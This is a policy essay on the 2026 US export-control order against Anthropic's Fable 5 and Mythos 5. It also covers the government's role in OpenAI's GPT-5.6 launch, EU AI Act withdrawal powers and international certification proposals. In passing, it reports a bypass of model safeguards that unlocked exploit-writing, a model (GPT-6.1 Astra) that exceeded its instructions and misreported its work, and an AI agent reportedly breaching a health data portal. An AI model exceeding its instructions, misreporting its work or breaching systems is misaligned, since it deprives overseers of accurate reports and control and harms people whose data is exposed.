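Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials about the problem. The bypass reportedly unlocked abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor and common to other models.

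Outsiders cannot check either account because the government has not published its evidence. Even if the danger was as serious as officials believed, the order was an odd response. It left American criminals able to use the same bypass and barred some of the engineers who might have fixed it from using the model.

After daily talks, Lutnick eased the requirement on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, in which he found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners. The partners listed in an annex could use Mythos 5, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. This restored access to the more dangerous of the two models for organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

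Lutnick also recorded a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not explain the phrase. If "releases" means that Anthropic will consult officials before it releases future models, the company gave up some control over those releases in exchange for getting its current models back.

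Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his reason, a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. One was to detect and address security problems proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Lutnick also wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Alignment with a country's interests is much vaguer than repairing a security flaw, which engineers can test, and it could cover what a model says about politics.

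### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, by which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

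The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is hard to reconcile with an order that also covered people with no apparent link to military intelligence in those countries, such as a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement because of that concern.

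A second objection is that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that Fable or Mythos would help someone make. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some item. Officials would normally identify the item, such as a missile part, and then control the information about it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

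The hardest question is whether a customer who sends a prompt and receives an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if technology or source code is released. A Fable customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as falling outside export control, and that Congress is considering a bill to bring remote access under it. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had this power.

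The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not count, because export rules already disregard a similar risk. They do not treat the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

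The comparison is helpful but not decisive. Stanford's Alpaca showed that distillation can be much easier than reconstructing source code, but not that a cheap copy would keep a leading model's hacking skills. A court might also ask why the government wanted to stop distillation by every foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, who had other ways to learn how the model worked.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which a model's answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, because the customer plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including answers that contain no such information.

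Other laws are no better suited to blocking a model. The US president has emergency powers over foreign transactions, and the Treasury has used them to stop some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has excluded "informational materials" from those powers, and a model's answers may qualify. If courts treat those answers as speech, an order that stops them in advance would also face the strong constitutional presumption against prior restraint.

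No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) says the company argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

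The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A future challenger would therefore have to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, and could not win merely by showing that a decision was unreasonable. The challenger may also get no ruling on whether an order was lawful if the government lifts it quickly. The order Anthropic received lasted 18 days, and the next developer to receive one will know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

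Members of Congress have also asked about those limits. In a letter of 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), House members told the department that its action raised important questions for American AI in general, not only for one model.

### A request to OpenAI and an unpublished framework

On the day Lutnick eased the order against Anthropic, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases.

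Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. Semafor called the partners "government-approved", whereas OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended, although no one has produced an order, a statute or a written reason for the delay.

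In early August the administration finished the framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed this without describing the contents, and that the White House was to discuss the framework with companies at a private meeting. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed what outsiders did not know, including who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments. Britain's institute can test models before release only if companies agree, so a developer's confidential promise to the US government could end that access without British officials knowing why.

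In September the White House and six companies signed an accord on audits and internal controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law. Londono objects that the accord makes the companies' duties clear but does not settle when the government may intervene, on what grounds or with what tools. He adds that enforcement could come from the Federal Trade Commission, which could take action against a company that breaks a public promise.

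On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what responsibility the federal government should have, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. If the period began with the appointment, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The task force's charter keeps industry as the main manager of risk and calls for recommendations to strengthen the government's response under existing authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Its reported mandate is to review and recommend, so it has no evident power to stop a release.

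### How close this comes to licensing

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, makes the fullest case for calling these events a licensing system. He concedes that no single step created one but thinks the steps together did, because the administration sets the standard, decides who gets early access and determines when the public may follow. He argues that other developers, having seen what happened to Anthropic, have reason to treat any request as an order. He adds that the secrecy would let a president favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Both cases are hypothetical, and he presents no evidence that either has happened.

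The main events differ a good deal in legal form.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal form | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Invitation to developers | None directly |
| 12 June | Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding licence requirement | Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide |
| 26 June | Second letter to Anthropic | Partial exemption | Selected partners regained Mythos 5 |
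| 26 June | Request about GPT-5.6 | None made public | OpenAI limited the launch |
| 30 June | Withdrawal of the June 12 controls | End of the licence requirement | Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July |
| Early August | Framework for new models | Voluntary and unpublished | Unknown |

The June letter was a licence requirement in the legal sense, because Lutnick prohibited an activity unless Anthropic had permission. He then granted exemptions when he was satisfied with the company's safeguards. But the requirement covered only two models from one company, lasted 18 days and was imposed after release.

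The GPT-5.6 case concerns the stage before release, where a licensing law would apply, but no law prohibited the release. Altman's message is good evidence that the government changed the launch, but weaker evidence that OpenAI feared punishment. A company might agree to a short delay because it shares the security concern, wants government contracts or hopes to influence the rules. Conner reasonably infers fear from the timing, but only OpenAI's internal discussions could confirm it.

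Two cases are weak evidence of a system. Stronger evidence would come from a developer that refused a request and released its model anyway, but no such case seems to be public. Until there is one, the cautious conclusion is that the government controlled the deployment of two companies' models in June 2026 and still has the means to do so again. Outsiders cannot tell whether every new frontier model now needs informal approval, because that depends on a framework they cannot read.

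The administration's defenders can point to the order's text, which disclaims licensing, and to the outcome in June. Officials believed that the safeguards on a model with dangerous hacking skills had failed. They used the only quick tool available, negotiated fixes and lifted the restriction within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Mondaq's account, which is less political, describes participation in the voluntary scheme as close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk security scrutiny and reputational damage.

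Clayton has defended the general approach. In an interview before his appointment, he rejected a pause in AI development and argued that consumer protection and product liability law can already deal with harms. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he compared AI with aviation, where the government had promoted both the industry and safety. The comparison supports more control than he appears to want, since an American manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the regulator certifies its design. His point about existing law also doesn't fit the government's conduct in June, when officials used an existing law in an unprecedented way instead of waiting for a harm and suing.

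It is also unclear whether the government treated companies even-handedly. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over its designation of the company as a "supply chain risk", and Just Security reports speculation that the government singled Anthropic out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, because officials were restricting a competitor too. However, they threatened Anthropic with prosecution, whereas they only made a request to OpenAI. The difference might be due to a real security flaw, Fable already being public, or the legal fight. Outsiders could have chosen between these explanations if the government had published its reasons.

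### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model (Article 91). The Commission can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code (Article 92). It may evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

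Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its basic duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request steps to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act sets no separate test for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, beyond a general condition that measures must be necessary and appropriate.

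The Act defines withdrawal and recall of AI systems separately. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means getting the system back from those who have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can do both for a hosted model by turning off access. If the model's weights are public, the provider can withdraw the official download, but a recall would depend on people deleting their copies.

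The Commission cannot shut off a model itself, but it can fine a provider that ignores a request under Article 93 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. This is enough to matter, but a company that expected to earn several times as much from a disputed model might be tempted to pay the fine rather than comply.

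Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Fable case ended in a similar bargain, but in Europe the commitments would become part of a formal decision.

The Commission has had these fining powers only since 2 August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It does not appear to have publicly ordered anyone to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the Act, so there is no case to judge how quickly it would act or whether it would be willing to remove a model that thousands of European businesses depend on.

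European authorities have used privacy law to remove AI services before. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after improving its privacy notices and adding an age check. As with Fable 5, officials used a law written for another purpose, and the developer shut off the whole service, then restored it after negotiations. The Italian authority, however, published its order and acted under a statute that clearly covered the activity it restricted.

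### The American and European routes compared

The next table compares the June letter with the procedure in the AI Act. The first column describes an actual event, but the second describes a power that the Commission seems not to have used, so European practice may turn out slower or weaker than the procedure suggests.

| | United States, June 2026 | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control law, on a disputed reading | Articles written for general-purpose models |
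| Trigger | A reported way round the safeguards | Breach of a duty, or concern about systemic risk |
| Speed | The same evening | Usually at least 10 working days for the provider to respond |
| Reasons | No specific details for the developer or the public | Exact grounds, given to the provider |
| Appeal | Federal courts, on narrow grounds | The EU's General Court, then the Court of Justice |
| Reach | Foreign nationals everywhere; in effect, all users | The EU market |
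| Sanction | Criminal and civil penalties | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

The American route had far wider effects than a European order would. A decision in Washington cut European companies off from Fable 5 within hours, though no European authority had found anything wrong with the model. Axios describes the uncertainty this caused among US allies, who lost a tool for cyber defence. A European order would leave the model available in the United States and Japan, unless the provider chose to apply one policy worldwide.

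The European route covers more kinds of danger than export law, which controls who receives something and so suits a fear that foreign spies will use a hacking tool. Export law would have done little about GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. If OpenAI had released that model anyway, the Commission could have demanded its test results and investigated a risk of loss of control. American officials would have had to ask OpenAI to reconsider or find a security argument for another letter.

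The weakness of the European system is delay, because the Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first if it hears the provider soon afterwards and reviews the measure. It should be more willing to do this when the potential harm is larger and the warning is more likely to be correct.

Suppose a dangerous model causes €10 million of damage a day, while turning off a safe one costs its users €5 million a day. Over two weeks an immediate order saves €140 million if the alarm is correct and wastes €70 million if it is false. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is correct, acting at once is better when:

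140 × p > 70 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever *p* is more than one third. If the dangerous model would cause €100 million of damage a day, the first figure rises to 1,400 and the required probability falls to about 5 per cent. Officials facing a possible catastrophe should therefore act on quite weak evidence. But if they often act on alarms that have a 5 per cent chance of being correct, about 19 orders in 20 will be mistakes, so an emergency power needs a quick way to end orders as much as a quick way to issue them.

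The American letter took effect at once, but nothing guaranteed that a mistaken order would end quickly. The government had no deadline for justifying the order and published no conditions for lifting it. The European procedure requires stated reasons and allows an appeal. However, an appeal does not suspend a measure unless the court orders it, and a full judgment usually takes years.

### Proposals for a statutory power

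Several critics of the June order want Congress to give the executive a clearer power to stop a model. An article in Just Security about Executive Order 14409 argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the courts would soon have stopped any attempt. In June, though, the government achieved much of the effect of licensing with one letter, and the courts never ruled on it. Just Security's article on the directive concludes that, without a statute, the government may have only private, one-off orders to use in an emergency unless it is willing to consider broader safety rules.

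The Center for American Progress wants the government to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These limits would also cover restrictions on open models, and they would apply under any statute, so officials could not avoid them by going back to export law. The Center mentions two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

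Anthropic has also called for a legal power to block models, including its own. Under its draft bill, a federal judge would decide whether to grant the Commerce Department's request for a halt. The company has an obvious interest in this design, since an official was able to halt its two best models without anyone else's agreement. The proposal still deserves consideration, because it would also bind Anthropic when an order was justified. The June letter let the department act without giving its reasons beforehand, or at all. Under the draft bill, the department would have had to show a judge why the reported bypass was dangerous, and Anthropic could have presented its evidence that other models had the same weakness.

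The SAFE AI Act would leave the decision with the Commerce Secretary, as in June, but would provide statutory authority and place government evaluators inside the companies. Officials would know more about a model before they acted, and could block it before release. Involving a judge need not cause a long delay, which is the main objection to it, because federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders within a day or so when a party shows that it faces immediate and irreparable harm. Judges' lack of expertise is a more serious problem. A judge would have a few hours to choose between the department's experts and the developer's on a question that specialists dispute, and might defer to whichever side cited national security.

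The two designs could be combined. The Secretary could order an immediate halt that expired after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it. The government could then act without waiting for a court, but it would have to produce its evidence within days to keep the halt in place. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the halt would have to come before publication, and a court that mistakenly let it expire could not correct the error once the weights were published.

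## International certification and coordination

A country can decide which models companies may sell on its territory, but it has little influence over how companies build and run models elsewhere. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An Australian licensing law would probably not have prevented this, because Australia cannot set conditions for how OpenAI trains and tests its agents in the United States.

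### Functions that need more than one state

A state that regulates frontier AI strictly may gain little safety by acting alone. Suppose ten companies build frontier models, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster that harms every country. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 9.6 per cent a year. If a state with two of the companies halves their risk through a licensing law, the chance falls only to about 8.6 per cent. Those two companies bear the cost of the law, while the other eight can carry on as before.

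A state acting alone can still test any model it can get access to, audit the developers on its territory, and keep a hosted model out of its own market. But only a state with authority over the developer or its data centres can refuse permission to train a model. States also differ in how widely they can withdraw one. The American order on Fable 5 cut off users worldwide, whereas a smaller country could have removed the model only from its own market.

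Other functions require at least two states. A government relies on other states to warn it about accidents in their territory, and two rivals that agree to limit their developers each need a way to check that the other has done so. Common standards are less essential, but without them a developer has to satisfy several sets of rules, and states may relax theirs to attract business.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

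The most detailed plan for dealing with these problems comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They want states to create an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Their plan leaves out AI that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. It would work like this:

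1. Member states agree on minimum standards for frontier AI.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to companies.
3. The organisation examines whether the country has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members may also stop exporting specialised chips, models and other inputs to those countries.

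As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that every country license frontier models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the companies that train them, and large data centres. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. Their illustrative threshold for models is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the current European threshold, though they expect the figure to change.

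The organisation would not normally deal with developers. This would protect trade secrets, since foreign inspectors would not need to enter a company such as OpenAI. It would also let a national regulator act quickly when a company breaks the rules, and let countries choose their own legal methods. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

A stricter version would certify a country only if its own law contained the trade bans. Normally, each state would rather leave the burden of punishing a country that breaks an agreement to others, so often nobody does it. If the ban is law, a government has to make a political effort to avoid enforcing it. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch. It could also unravel if one important market left, because other members might then stop enforcing the bans too.

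The main weakness of certifying countries is that a good regulator can still miss a bad product, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737 MAX. A government might also be lenient with a developer it regards as a national asset, and an organisation that examined only the country's laws and procedures would struggle to notice.

### Aircraft, ships and banks

Trager and colleagues base their plan on three existing organisations. One of them, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and publishes the results. It cannot ground aircraft, so national authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) do the enforcing. They can restrict a country's airlines if its regulator falls short. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep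 their American routes but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating more than two years later.

Shipping works in much the same way. The International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports can detain ships or refuse them entry. A shipowner who registers a vessel in a country with lax rules still has to satisfy inspectors wherever it docks.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, checks whether a country has suitable laws and uses 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work in practice. It puts countries with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists, and foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

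In all three cases, members control something that outsiders need, and compliance can be checked at an airport, a port or a bank. The countries with the largest markets have also been among the enforcers. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But the clearest successes in the study were treaties about trade and finance themselves, so it is weaker evidence that trade bans would make a safety agreement work.

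Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt. Customs officers can inspect a ship, but they cannot tell whether the engineers who designed a car used an uncertified model. A hosted service is easier to control than a model with public weights. A government can act against the companies that sell the service or process payments for it, much as it uses banks to stop money laundering, but a model with public weights may have no seller and no payments.

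States also agree much more about what makes an aircraft safe than about what makes a model safe. Engineers have investigated plane crashes for a century, and no government wants its citizens to fly in a dangerous plane. Governments competing over AI may regard a risky model as an advantage. Slow audits are also a problem. The Financial Action Task Force can take 18 months to evaluate a country, and developers would release several new frontier models in that time.

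### When joining pays

Whether a country joins depends largely on what it would lose by staying out. Suppose country A has the biggest developers and a large home market, country B buys much of its AI abroad, and country C is small but has a few developers. The table gives invented figures, in billions of dollars a year.

| Country | Gain from AI trade with A | Gain from AI trade with B | Gain from AI trade with C | Cost of meeting the standards |
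|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| B | 30 | – | 4 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 6 | – | 4 |

If A joins, the others have good reason to follow. B would pay $10 billion to keep trade worth $34 billion, and C would pay $4 billion to keep trade worth $16 billion.

But A would pay $40 billion to keep trade worth only $25 billion, and it might not even lose that trade by staying out. If A stayed out, B would have to give up $30 billion of trade with A and pay $10 billion in costs to keep $4 billion of trade with C. B would therefore leave, C would have no reason to stay, and A could trade with both of them as before.

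A could still decide to join for the extra safety. If A expects B and C to remain members without it, that extra safety must be worth at least $15 billion a year to A. This is the value of a 1.5 percentage point fall in the annual chance of a disaster that would cost A $1 trillion. If A expects the organisation to collapse without it, the extra safety must be worth at least $40 billion a year, equivalent to a fall of 4 percentage points.

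B could also put pressure on A if it controlled an essential input. Suppose A cannot make advanced chips without B's machines, and losing them would cost A another $30 billion a year. A would then lose $55 billion by staying out, so it would be better off joining. The Netherlands has some of this power because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. However, the threat works only if A believes that B would sacrifice its own trade. Writing the bans into B's law makes the threat more credible, but B could still change the law or leave.

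The United States resembles A because it has most of the leading developers and a large domestic market. A certification scheme would be hard to sustain if the United States opposed it, but US leadership of a scheme could put strong pressure on smaller countries.

The United States already uses trade in this way, without an international organisation. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted companies based in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that the requirement is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures.

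The rule shows that a state with control over chips can impose conditions on third countries quickly. But its purpose is to keep technology from a rival, and the Commerce Department alone decides who gets a licence. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, Malaysia could help write the standards and would know what it had to do to be certified. Certification might still not be enough, because Trager and colleagues expect exporting states to apply other criteria as well.

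### Inspectors on the nuclear model

The best-known alternative to certifying countries is an international inspectorate like the IAEA, whose own staff visit nuclear sites. An AI version could send inspectors into data centres and developers' offices. Its main advantage is that it would depend less on the honesty and competence of national regulators.

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with the uranium and plutonium it actually holds, and treat missing material as a warning. This method would not detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Chips are easier to monitor because inspectors can count them and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry that would record the owner of each specialised chip. Such a registry would show who could train a large model, but not what the model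 could do.

Inspectors also need to know where to look. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared but did not discover the country's secret weapons programme. Large data centres are difficult to hide because they use a lot of electricity, but an inspector might not be able to tell from outside whether one was training a frontier model or serving ordinary customers.

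A bigger difference between nuclear and AI inspection is who would have to accept it. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, and most IAEA checks are on countries without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers share an interest in keeping it that way. An AI inspectorate would have to examine the United States and China first, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of looking for secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear technology.

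The United States and China could also veto any serious penalties in the UN Security Council. Members of a certification scheme could restrict trade without the Council's approval, although the example of A suggests that they might not. A design combining elements of both could have national regulators supervise developers and international inspectors count chips.

### What exists at the end of 2026

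No international body can yet certify a country's AI regulation, inspect a developer without permission or order anyone to withdraw a model. Existing bodies mostly gather evidence, compare tests and hold talks.

The network of AI safety institutes does the most practical work. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, started it in November 2024. In a pilot exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Any future certification would need this kind of work, because a country cannot rely on another's test results if the two would score the same model differently. But the network cannot require developers to submit models or members to act on results.

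Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. It gives officials in different countries a common account of the evidence, but it is not binding and does not recommend particular policies.

The United Nations now has a similar body with a wider remit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. Its role is scientific, so it cannot regulate anyone. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* says that there are 40 members and that the first full assessment is due in 2027. The panel's preliminary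 report of July 2026 covers seven areas, from AI science and security to culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Many supporters of such panels hope to repeat the success of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *International AI Institutions* gives two reasons to doubt that they can. The climate panel followed nearly two decades of international scientific assessments, and climate researchers have rich public data, while companies often restrict access to the data that AI researchers need.

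Politics is another difficulty. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) argues that such a panel has to be independent enough for scientists to trust it and attentive enough to politics for governments to use it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that it can be non-political, because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice. This objection applies more to questions about opportunities, such as how quickly poorer countries should adopt AI, than to whether a model can break into a simulated network, which is much less a matter of opinion.

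The panel's work feeds into the UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and new co-chairs are planning the second, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue cannot impose rules, but it may help governments agree on them later.

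China has sponsored a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founders, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Unlike the network of institutes, it has a treaty and a headquarters, but its published aims do not include inspecting developers or penalising members.

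### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue".

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would be useful even without a treaty, because China is not among the institutes' founding members and neither country wants to rely on tests it does not understand.

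Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account mentioned greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trager and colleagues had expected slower progress on military AI, yet it produced the most specific commitment that Bessent described. That commitment was also easy to make, since neither side has announced any way to check it.

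The incident channel could become the most useful part of the arrangement, but much about it is undecided. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted in September that the White House had not specified when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

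Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own developers report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The first step is an obstacle for the United States. It has no general federal reporting law for frontier AI, and California's narrow definition of an incident leaves out many losses of control, so the federal government may never receive the warnings it would need to pass on.

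### One central body or several

According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the UN panel found more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, but they are fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested. This supports the case for a central body. A single organisation could set one standard, so that developers could not move to the country with the weakest rules. A poor country with three AI experts could send them to one set of meetings instead of ten. A central body could also offer states benefits for accepting supervision, such as the access to safe AI technology in Trager and colleagues' plan.

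A failure in a central body can also affect every country that relies on it. If its members disagree, no other organisation can take over the work, and if its founders give it the wrong job, changing the treaty may take years. The great powers would also fight over control, and might demand permanent seats or votes weighted by the size of their economies, which smaller states would oppose. The IAEA deals with this partly by reserving ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. For a similar rule to work in an AI organisation, all sides would have to agree on how to measure which countries are most advanced in AI, or at least on who should judge.

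Membership is already divided, since none of the countries that Xinhua names as founders of the Shanghai organisation was a founding member of the institutes' network. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give real power over its developers to a body that the other leads.

The case for several bodies is strongest for scientific work. Governments have more reason to believe a conclusion about a risk if two panels reach it independently, though Bengio's leading role in both panels makes them less independent. Incident warnings also don't need a central body. The government of the country where an accident happens can contact the affected country directly, and going through an international secretariat may be slower.

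Certification needs to be more unified, because trade restrictions depend on a shared list of qualifying countries. If an American-led organisation and a Chinese-led one each certified only their own members, their lists would divide the market along political lines without showing which countries regulated AI well. The two organisations could avoid this by accepting each other's certificates, but only if they used similar standards and trusted each other's audits.

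Aviation regulation is a compromise between having one body and having many. A UN agency sets minimum standards and audits states, while national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports do most of the safety work. Under a proposal by Trager and colleagues, a small group of countries could start such a system for AI and admit others later. The group would need at least one member with a market or a technology that outsiders could not easily do without.

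## Which functions are specific to AI

If controlling frontier AI is much like controlling drugs or aircraft, governments can adapt existing laws and hire people who already know the work. But adapted laws probably won't cover any part of the work that is new.

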